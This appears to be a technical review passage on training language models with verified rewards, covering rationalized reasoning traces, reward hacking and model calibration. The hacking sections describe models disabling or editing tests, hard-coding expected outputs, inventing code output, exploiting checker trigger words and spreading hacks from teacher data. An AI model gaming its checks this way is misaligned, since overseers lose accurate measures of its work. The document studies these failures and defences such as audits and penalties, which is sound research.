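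STaR mixes rationalized traces, generated with the correct answer given, with traces generated without it, which reduces the harm. In a replication of this mix, 46% of Qwen3-8B's traces were rationalized, and accuracy was 4.0 points lower than without them. For a weaker model with more room to improve, the difference was 1.5 points, and training on the mix still raised accuracy from 79.6% to 90.7%.

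The mathematics-trained students showed no clear loss on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option, but the traces can still get worse on such questions. In Jiang and colleagues' medical data, the teacher had seen the answer for 4.3% of the traces. Retraining without those traces reduced the increase in step errors on 500 questions from 16.0 to 11.8 points, so they accounted for about a quarter of the increase.

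### Sampling the right traces for a known answer

The problem lies in how the developer conditions on the correct answer, since filtering conditions on it too. When the model writes traces unaided, those that pass the filter follow the fixed target described earlier, the original model restricted to its correct responses. When the model sees the answer and has to justify it, its traces follow a different distribution, and the filter can't correct this because almost all of them pass.

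Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, tried to sample from the correct distribution. Korman trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO until it stopped improving, then trained a second model, the inverse model, to reproduce the original model's successful traces given the question and the answer. Korman added a loss term to make successful traces more probable than failed ones, because the inverse model otherwise tended to ignore the answer. For new problems, Korman kept a trace from the inverse model only if the original model could reach the correct answer from it, then fine-tuned the original model on the kept traces.

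The table shows results on hard Countdown problems, which the original model solved at most a quarter of the time.

| Training on new problems | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Model's own correct traces (RFT) | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Inverse model's traces | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| More GRPO | 0.23 | 0.79 |

Traces written with knowledge of the answer can therefore help, at least for a very small model on Countdown. This puzzle is a favourable case because its answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals most of the solution. On GSM8K, where the answer is a single number, pass@1 on hard problems was 0.15, compared with 0.13 for RFT. Over all GSM8K problems, training only on inverse traces lowered pass@1 from 0.82 to 0.76. Korman didn't check the validity of the steps either, and a trace that only stated the answer would pass the filter.

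### Dropping wrong answers, and hard problems with them

These methods exist because a filter discards every problem that has no correct trace. In Korman's experiment, the original model failed all 32 attempts on 17% of the new problems, so RFT and GRPO could learn nothing from those problems. The inverse model produced usable traces for 30% of them, or about 5% of the whole set.

A developer with a stronger teacher can instead keep the teacher's failed traces or have the teacher repair them. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. The teachers were two DeepSeek V4 models, and the students had 3 to 4 billion parameters. One training set contained all the teachers' traces, including those with wrong answers. For another, a teacher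 that failed a question was given the correct answer and revised its reasoning.

| Student | All traces, as written | Wrong traces revised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.1% / 45.6% | 47.8% / 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 51.5% / 50.4% | 50.9% / 49.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 57.3% / 62.4% | 58.8% / 61.3% |
| Average | 51.6% / 52.8% | 52.5% / 52.7% |

In each cell, the first figure is accuracy with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and the second with up to 2,048. Revising the wrong traces helped in three of the six comparisons and hurt in the other three. With only one run per figure, the differences are too small to show that either set is better. When the teacher saw the answer to every question and only had to explain it, the students did worse.

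The revised set kept every question but also exposed the teacher to answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing wrong traces. It does suggest that wrong answers in the training data hurt these students less than one might expect. Goncharov and colleagues gained more by adding 256 bare answers, for randomly chosen questions, to every 1,024 traces, which raised average accuracy to 55.1%.

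## Reward hacking under verified rewards

Training can also teach a model to get wrong answers accepted. A *hack* is a response that the verifier accepts but that fails the intended task. If a hack passes because of something the policy can do again, such as using a certain word or editing the tests, training makes that behaviour more common, as it does with correct solutions.

### Errors the policy can repeat

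Suppose two verifiers both accept every correct response and 5% of wrong ones. One makes its mistakes at random. The other accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, which appears in 5% of wrong responses. Both pass 14.5% of responses to the hard prompt, as in the earlier example with the same error rates.

Suppose the policy learns to reproduce exactly the responses that passed. With either verifier, 69% of its new responses are correct and 31% are wrong. The random verifier rejects 95% of those wrong responses in the next round, which leaves 98% of the passing responses correct. The phrase verifier accepts all of them again, so its false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 100%, and the correct share stays at 69% in every later round. Selection has multiplied the share of hacks by 6.9, the same factor as the share of correct responses.

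The same error occurs with GRPO. In a large group on this prompt, a wrong response gets an average advantage of −0.27 with the random verifier, while a hack gets +2.43 with the phrase verifier, the same as a correct response.

A repeatable error is harmful only if the policy finds a general way to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe a run on programming problems with incomplete tests, in which the errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. The tests had different gaps on different problems, so training probably had no single habit to reinforce.

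### When hacks outgrow correct responses

Exact filtering keeps the ratio of hacks to correct responses fixed, but gradient training can change it because an update on one response also changes the probability of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the ratio rises. They assume a fixed verifier with no false negatives and model training as smooth movement along the exact gradient of the acceptance rate.

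Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction a of responses, and a fraction q of the accepted responses are hacks. The fraction of correct responses is then a × (1 − q). The average reward depends only on a, so it can rise while correctness falls. If a goes from 40% to 95% while q goes from 50% to 90%, the average reward more than doubles, but the share of correct responses falls from 20% to 9.5%.

Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probability of giving a correct response, a hack and a rejected response. The hacked share grows exactly when

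(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term is leakage from correctness to hacks. It is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. This could happen if correct responses tend to sound more confident than rejected ones, and hacks sound more confident still. Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses.

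In the simplest case, the policy chooses among one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, with a separate adjustable score for each. The leakage is then −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the hacked share grows only if q is above one half. The more common kind of accepted response becomes even more common relative to the other. In a language model, responses share parameters, so leakage can take other values. When hacks are very rare, hack bias is close to zero and the sign of the leakage determines whether hacks spread.

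The condition applies to a single point in training, and the gradients change as it proceeds. In simulated decision problems, Moya and colleagues found that correctness rose when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they initially made up 30%, and fell when they initially made up 50%.

They also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that required replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Hacks and correct responses were about equally common at the start, so their initial frequencies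 don't explain why hacks became dominant. The reason is probably that copying a hint is easier to learn than applying the rules.

### Triggers added to an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added known errors to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained each model for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, then measured pass@1 on 500 new problems.

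| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
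| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered accuracy by a few points, and the models learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. False positives that the models could trigger did far more damage, though how much depended on the trigger. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models began with that word and still mostly worked through the sum. Accuracy stopped rising once every response passed, because GRPO had no differences in reward left to learn from. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote code that nothing executed and made up its output, so training replaced the arithmetic with guessing.

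To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, computed from the true verdicts, of the responses that contain the trigger. It is positive if those responses are correct more often than others. They trained OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage also spread, because the model learned them along with correct solutions. This resembles positive leakage in Moya and colleagues' condition.

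Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage disappeared. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of the original model's responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.14. The model stopped using it and reached a true reward of 0.89, close to the result of clean training. "Reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13, but appeared in 12.8% of responses. With that phrase as the trigger, the model ended up repeating its prompt, and its true reward fell to 0.02.

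A false positive also has to be reliable for models to exploit it. When the "python" trigger worked half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. A correct answer always passes, so solving the problem eventually earns more reward than an unreliable trick. This explains the result at 50% better than the low conditional advantage Gupta and Joshi cite, which is computed from the true verdicts and doesn't depend on how often the trigger works.

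The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much accuracy the models would lose. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted them on both sides. But models trained with the one-sided checker ended up less accurate, perhaps because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The checker error triggered by the word "python" had no effect on a smaller, instruction-trained model, because that model never wrote the word.

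These triggers are artificial, but language-model judges have natural ones. In one run that Gupta and Joshi review, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same short opening phrase, which the judge accepted. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on MATH, mostly into empty responses. Fine-tuning the judge to reject known triggers prevented such collapses, but a new search found other strings that the judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

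### Lists of labels instead of rules

A verifier can apply its test perfectly and still accept hacks if the test measures the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound and others westbound, and must write a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the rule gives each listed train the right label, so a response that names the eastbound trains one by one passes without stating a general rule. The pass rate therefore overstates how often the model finds one.

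Helff and colleagues detect these lists by renaming all the trains and cars and checking the same response again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. They found no lists from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which they classify as models trained without RLVR. The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3 produced them regularly. Of the 498 cases, 458 came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some lists were written as rules that mentioned particular cars by name, which makes them harder to spot.

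The comparison between models is suggestive at best, because the models differ in much more than RLVR. Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an experiment in which they trained two copies of the same model with the same procedure and changed only the verifier. With the original, looser verifier, a gap between the reward and the score after renaming opened midway through training and kept widening. With a verifier that applied the renaming test, the gap stayed close to zero. This shows that the looser verifier caused the hacking in that model, although the experiment covers only one kind of puzzle.

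### Hacks inherited from a teacher

Correctness filters can also let reward hacks spread from one model to another. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the number puzzle Countdown into a programming task with a solution file and a test file. The model can solve the puzzle, or it can change the problem or the tests so that a wrong solution passes. The reward depends on the tests, and the researchers separately check whether the original puzzle was solved.

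The researchers first trained eight models directly with GRPO. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then fine-tuned those six on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept all 15,599 traces that passed the tests, as developers commonly do. Roughly 190 of these, or about 1.2%, were hacks.

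Two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, hacked heavily. In both, hacking took hold within 100 steps and peaked at 80% to 90% of responses. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The paper's abstract describes about 1% contamination as sufficient, which is true of only two of the six models.

A likely reason is that GRPO can reinforce only behavior that appears in its samples. If a model hacks once in 10,000 responses, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight responses contains a hack. If it hacks in 1% of responses, about 8% of groups contain one. Fine-tuning on a few hacks can therefore make hacking frequent enough for reinforcement learning to amplify it.

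The proportion of hacks in the fine-tuning set seems to matter more than their number. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the set at 2,000 traces and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked in about 80% of responses at all three levels. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than in the larger set that had left the same model hacking in under 20% of responses. Two other small models hacked in about 19% and 40% of responses at the 5% level, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher levels.

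The fine-tuning data also influenced which hack the model used. After learning from o4-mini's traces, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the tests. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the problem instead.

### How far learned hacking spreads

Hacking learned on Countdown-Code carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, along with some of the tests. GPT-5-nano judged whether the solutions that passed those tests had copied the expected outputs. The flagged share rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

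The models had learned to tamper with files, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers, so something broader than a single trick carried over. The size of the increase is less certain, because GPT-5-nano's ratings had only moderate to substantial agreement with those of human judges. The measure also covers only solutions that passed the visible tests, so it would rise if the models produced fewer honest solutions, even with no additional hacks.

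Model families also differ in how readily hacking spreads to new types of exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning on some exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models hacked more often on types they hadn't trained on. Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack, and were slow to learn hacking through reinforcement learning. Results from Qwen models, which dominate this literature, may therefore understate how far hacking spreads in other models.

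The effects of reward hacking may extend beyond programming. Khalifa and colleagues cite 2025 Anthropic research in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code.

The October 2026 review by Gupta and Joshi reports exploit rates from 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models on tasks where a script grades an agent's work. Hardening the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. These rates depend heavily on how many loopholes the graders contain, so they aren't estimates of how often the models hack in everyday use. On an older benchmark where the tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by hacking, frontier models cheated in up to 76% of cases.

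### Hacking after training on honest solutions

All these experiments rewarded at least some hacks or trained the model to imitate them. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) made a model hack more often by training it only on honest solutions.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program had to treat the faulty case as a special exception. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required such exceptions, and 28% of its responses were hacks. To find honest responses, the researchers drew ten per problem and used a language model to filter out the hacks. Azarbal then read many of the remaining responses, searched for suspicious words, and removed two or three hacks that the filter had missed, leaving 146 examples. The researchers fine-tuned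 the model on these examples without the system prompt.

On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before. This increase depended on removing the system prompt during fine-tuning. When the researchers left the prompt in place, the same solutions made the model hack less.

The problem comes from the distribution the traces were drawn from, not from labelling errors. The labels were meant to mark whether the final program was honest, and as far as anyone could tell, they were all correct. A perfect verifier would have selected the same data. Filtering normally moves a model towards its own passing responses to a prompt. Here it moved the model's behaviour under a neutral prompt towards its honest responses under a different prompt. The effect resembles the earlier results on traces written towards a known answer, where the model was also given information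 while writing that was absent in training.

Azarbal and colleagues think the reasoning in the traces explains most of the effect. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test case was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered adding exceptions for the faulty tests but then wrote the correct program. Training rewarded that reasoning along with the program.

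A made-up example shows how this could raise hacking. Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its responses, and hacks in 30% of those and 2% of the rest. Its overall hacking rate is 4.8%. If training raises the share of responses with such thoughts to 50% and halves both hacking rates, the overall rate rises to 8%, because the fivefold increase in such thoughts outweighs the lower hacking rates.

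The same example suggests that the effect might reverse in a model that already hacks a lot, because training has less room to make the model think about the tests more often. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high rates. In every model, though, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

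Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though nothing in their content expresses it, probably doesn't explain the whole effect. It works mainly between copies of the same base model, but the other models were affected too. It may still contribute, since GPT-4o-mini showed the strongest effect.

One commenter on the post proposed that the filter changes which problems remain. Some problems offer little opportunity to hack, so a model can talk about passing the tests and still write an honest program. If the filter removes the problems where hacking is tempting, the remaining traces mostly teach the model to talk about passing the tests. Azarbal replied that drawing ten responses per problem keeps most of the tempting problems in the data. If the model hacks a problem 80% of the time, at least one of ten responses will be honest with 89% probability.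 This answers the objection only if the data set contains one response per problem, because problems with little hacking still dominate if it keeps every honest response.

Other commenters questioned how surprising the result was. Developers already make a prompt's effects permanent by fine-tuning without the prompt, so some of its influence should survive. It is unusual, however, that the influence survived after the researchers had removed every response in which the prompt had led the model to hack. Azarbal and colleagues also stressed that the training and test problems came from the same distribution, but a commenter pointed out that the responses did not, because filtering removed hacks only from the training data.

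The post also reports that training on honest solutions without the prompt caused nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the prompt left in. This result is less striking than it sounds, because a model trained with the prompt left in can learn to hack only when told to. A fairer comparison would remove the prompt in both cases, and hacking rose the most when the researchers trained on hacks without the prompt.

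Turner sees the result as support for the view that reward strengthens whatever computations produced a response, not only the response itself. A more cautious reading is that training made the written reasoning more likely without necessarily strengthening the internal process that first produced it. If fine-tuning on the programs without the reasoning still increased hacking, the reasoning couldn't be the main cause. The post doesn't include this test, and its evidence comes from one set of programming problems and a multiple-choice version of it.

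Azarbal and colleagues consider this mechanism "almost certainly not" the reason that current frontier models hack, because standard RLVR uses the same prompt for sampling and training. But a developer who generates data with special instructions and removes them before fine-tuning creates a mismatch between the two prompts, and a better verifier won't fix it.

### What the verdicts cannot reveal

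To reduce hacking, a developer has to know which accepted responses are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't learn this from the training record, even if it includes every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient. Their argument compares two worlds with the same verifier. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are hacks. Training uses only the verdicts, so it produces the same records in both worlds. An alarm based on those records that goes off 80% of the time when there are hacks therefore also goes off 80% of the time when there are none.

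Even when hacks are known to exist, no detector is guaranteed to identify them from the verdicts alone. For any accepted response, some way of labeling responses correct or wrong fits all the verdicts but makes the detector err on that response at least half the time. No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct responses. If the hacks and the correct responses swapped labels, the record would stay the same, but the adjustment would suppress correct responses. This also applies to a KL penalty, which uses only the policy and the verifier.

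The proofs allow every labelling that fits the verdicts, including absurd ones that mark a valid solution wrong and a copied hint right. They therefore don't rule out that a person or another model could recognize hacks by reading the responses. Such a reader uses outside knowledge of what a correct solution looks like, and the theorems show that some knowledge of this kind is necessary.

Moya and colleagues get it from audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is actually correct. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of the hacks found by audits. Their corrected update is

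g − λ × (the part of h perpendicular to g)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting all of h could also make correct responses less likely, since the two kinds share parameters. Using only the perpendicular part leaves the growth of the acceptance rate unchanged at that moment. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so whatever the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

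The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every hack the policy produces and the correction outweighs the reward's push towards hacks. It also assumes no false negatives. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, those responses could become rarer and total correctness could fall.

On the digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% correct responses. The correction raised this to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they audited each with a probability of 25%. The 95.2% result is more informative, because auditing everything amounts to having a perfect verifier. It suggests that partial audits can be enough, at least when the audits are always right and all the hacks are of one kind.

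Human demonstrations are another source of outside information. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) supplements the verifier's reward with a learned reward for resembling human solutions. On Countdown-Code, this nearly matched training on the true reward and led to very little hacking, even though 10% of the demonstrations were hacks. The learned reward may have limited hacking because a policy that hacked far more than 10% of the time would no longer resemble the demonstrations.

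Occasional access to a true verifier can also help. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues used an exact checker once every ten steps, which was enough to overcome most plateaus. Preventing the "python" collapse took an exact check every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct answers. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so only the exact checks provided a training signal.

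### Screening and penalties

Once a monitor flags a response as a hack, the training program can drop it or penalize it. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, one is correct, three are hacks and four fail without hacking. The table shows the GRPO advantages under each option, using a penalty that cancels the reward for passing.

| Treatment of hacks | Correct | Hack | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
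| None | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Dropped from the group | +2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Reward set to 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

Dropping hacks from training stops rewarding them but doesn't discourage them. When training makes honest failures less likely, some of their probability can shift to hacks. Penalizing hacks lowers their probability directly.

Researchers compared penalties and screening by training Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the code that ran the tests. The original model tried this in 0.09% of responses. After 200 steps of GRPO without a countermeasure, it hacked in about 79%. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both resulting models were at least as good at programming as a model trained without the loophole.

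Screening removed every successful hack from training, but in some correct responses the model had also tried to replace the tests, and these attempts became more common. As in the perfect-labels experiment, filtering out the bad outcome did not remove the behaviour that went with it.

The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. Across all of these monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. One monitor, a language-model judge, was right only about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of hacks. Penalizing the responses it flagged still prevented hacking, whereas two of the three runs that screened them out ended in hacking. Penalties also discouraged honest responses that the monitor flagged by mistake. At equal monitor accuracy, screening left programming performance 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to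 4.3). The counts are rough because each condition had only three runs, and most runs had either almost no hacking or a lot of it.

The penalty failed in only one case, because it was too small. If a hack earns 1 and a monitor catches 90% of hacks and deducts 1 for each, hacking still earns 0.1 on average, more than an honest failure. Deducting 4/3 instead lowers the average to −0.2.

Khalifa and colleagues found that even small penalties can reduce hacking if the model has a good chance of solving the problem honestly. They cut the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, which was still more than the 0 for an honest failure. Hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nevertheless fell below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. This model could solve many of the puzzles honestly, so a hack often earned less than the group average. On harder problems, where no response in the group is correct,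 training would still reinforce hacking despite the same penalties. The penalties also reduced hacking on HumanEval, from 38% to 15% with the largest one.

Telling the model not to modify the tests suppressed hacking faster, but the stricter wording drove the share of correct solutions to zero. Removing o4-mini's hacks before fine-tuning worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, more than with any other method. Screening can therefore work very well before a model has learned to hack. It requires checking the true outcome of each stored trace only once, whereas a penalty needs a monitor throughout training. In Countdown-Code that monitor is easy to run, because every hack alters either the tests or the problem definition and can be found by comparing the files with the originals.

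## Overconfidence after training on correctness

A model can answer more questions correctly and still give inaccurate estimates of how likely each answer is to be right. This matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on an answer or have a person check it. A confidence score estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, and an overconfident model's scores are too high on average.

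### Measuring confidence

Researchers read a model's confidence in three ways:

- Stated confidence: the number the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right.
- Token probability: the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer or of its whole response.
- Agreement: the share of sampled responses that reach the same answer.

These measures of confidence can differ widely. On the prime-number problem, a model might reach 77 in half its attempts, state a confidence of 80%, and still assign "77" a probability of 0.999 once its trace has reached that answer.

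A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts responses into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (share of responses in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score is the average of (q − correct)², where q is the confidence and correct is 1 or 0. Lower is better for both measures. A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random correct response has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is no better than chance at ranking correct responses above wrong ones.

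The table applies these measures to the earlier example of 1,000 responses, of which 600 were correct.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every response | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for every response | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for sound traces, 0.3 for unsound ones | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Something similar happens with real models. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), recalibrating the scores greatly reduced the Brier score, but the recalibrated scores were at best about 4% better than always stating the benchmark's pass rate.

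Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall because accuracy rises, even if confidence doesn't change. A model whose confidence is always 0.95 has an ECE of 0.35 at 60% accuracy and 0.15 at 80%.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, guessing earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours guessing. This reward also doesn't penalise overconfidence, because a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model states 30% or 100% confidence.

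Whether a reward that ignores stated confidence ends up raising it depends on which confidence levels tend to accompany correct answers. In the last row of the table, the average confidence is 0.6 over all responses but 0.75 over correct ones, so imitating the correct responses raises it to 0.75. The model stays calibrated if it also learns to write sound traces 75% of the time, which raises its accuracy to 75%, but it becomes overconfident if it learns only the confident wording.

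The reward affects agreement more directly. Suppose a model can't distinguish between questions of a certain kind, and the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. Maximizing p, the probability of a correct answer, leads the model to always answer A. Its samples then all agree, but only 70% are right. Maximizing log p leads it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. The share of samples giving each answer then matches the chance that the answer is right, although accuracy falls to 58%. The choice between p and log p can therefore affect calibration as well as the weight on hard prompts.

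### What a correct-only filter removes

RFT keeps only correct traces, whatever confidence they state. A lucky guess marked "20% sure" and a careful derivation marked "99% sure" are equally good training examples, so the model can't learn from the kept data when its confidence should be low. The filter also removes every "I don't know", because an abstention never matches the answer key.

This argument has not been established empirically. RFT doesn't have to make a model certain, because the model also imitates any hesitation in the traces that pass the filter. The studies closest to testing the argument all change something else as well.

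The most direct test comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled 50 responses per question and replaced the confidence stated in each with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if not). Fine-tuning on the confidence of only the correct responses gave worse calibration than fine-tuning on the confidence of all responses. This may be because the target for a correct response is never below 0.51, so the model sees no examples of low confidence. Ordinary RFT would instead keep whatever confidence the model had stated in each trace.

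*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on its own correct traces for GSM8K and TriviaQA. The training data also included tasks in which the model judged answers, which could teach calibration directly.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with a model of the same size fine-tuned on the filtered data from DeepSeek-R1's development. On AIME problems, the fine-tuned model was more accurate (46.7% versus 11.3%), and its stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (0.342 versus 0.760), meaning it was better calibrated. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, both models were about 6% accurate, but the fine-tuned model had the higher calibration error (0.719 versus 0.625). Training on selected traces therefore doesn't always harm calibration, but the benefit may not extend to questions where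 reasoning doesn't help.

The fine-tuned model also abstained far less. On two sets of factual questions, it left 102 unanswered, while the instruction-tuned model left 1,136. A version with further reinforcement learning left 103, so abstentions had already fallen before that training, which fits the argument about filtering. But the instruction-tuned model's own alignment training may have taught it to abstain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

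### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They report that overconfidence on AIME 2024, measured by positive calibration error (PCE), rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but their results table gives these figures as averages over five benchmarks. PCE counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, while expected calibration error (ECE) counts all bins. On AIME 2024 itself, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505 while ECE fell from 0.461 to 0.370.

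The paper's formula defines PCE as one part of ECE, so PCE can't be larger than ECE. The reported PCE values are larger, so they must come from a different calculation. They may be averages over only the responses in overconfident bins. If so, they show that those responses became more overconfident, but they don't show that overall calibration worsened.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on commonsense questions and content moderation. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples per task and used the probability of the answer token as the model's confidence. Averaged over the models and four test sets, GRPO raised accuracy from 80.1% to 86.0% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.182 to 0.133. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy less,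 to 83.2%, but lowered ECE more, to 0.063.

This comparison is weak evidence about RFT, because the supervised data contained only the correct labels and no reasoning. The supervised models answered directly, and cross-entropy training favours calibrated probabilities, as it does in outcome reward models. The GRPO models first wrote a trace, which usually settled the answer. To show this, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's trace with one that was written for another question and reached a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. After a trace, the answer token's probability mostly measures how clearly the trace points to an answer, not whether the answer is right.

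*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured stated confidence before and after RLVR on a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table lists its results alongside those of the other studies.

| Model | Confidence | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Ma and colleagues) | Token probability | Five mathematics sets | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
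| Qwen3-8B (Ma and colleagues) | Stated | Five mathematics sets | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Three Qwen3 models (Yaldiz and colleagues) | Token probability | Four decision sets | 80.1% → 86.0% | 0.182 → 0.133 | not reported |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (Zeng and colleagues) | Stated | AIME | 46.7% → 57.7% | 0.342 → 0.222 | 0.847 → 0.873 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (Zeng and colleagues) | Stated | AIME | 65.7% → 51.3% | 0.240 → 0.183 | 0.813 → 0.928 |
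| Qwen2.5-7B (Damani and colleagues) | Stated | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
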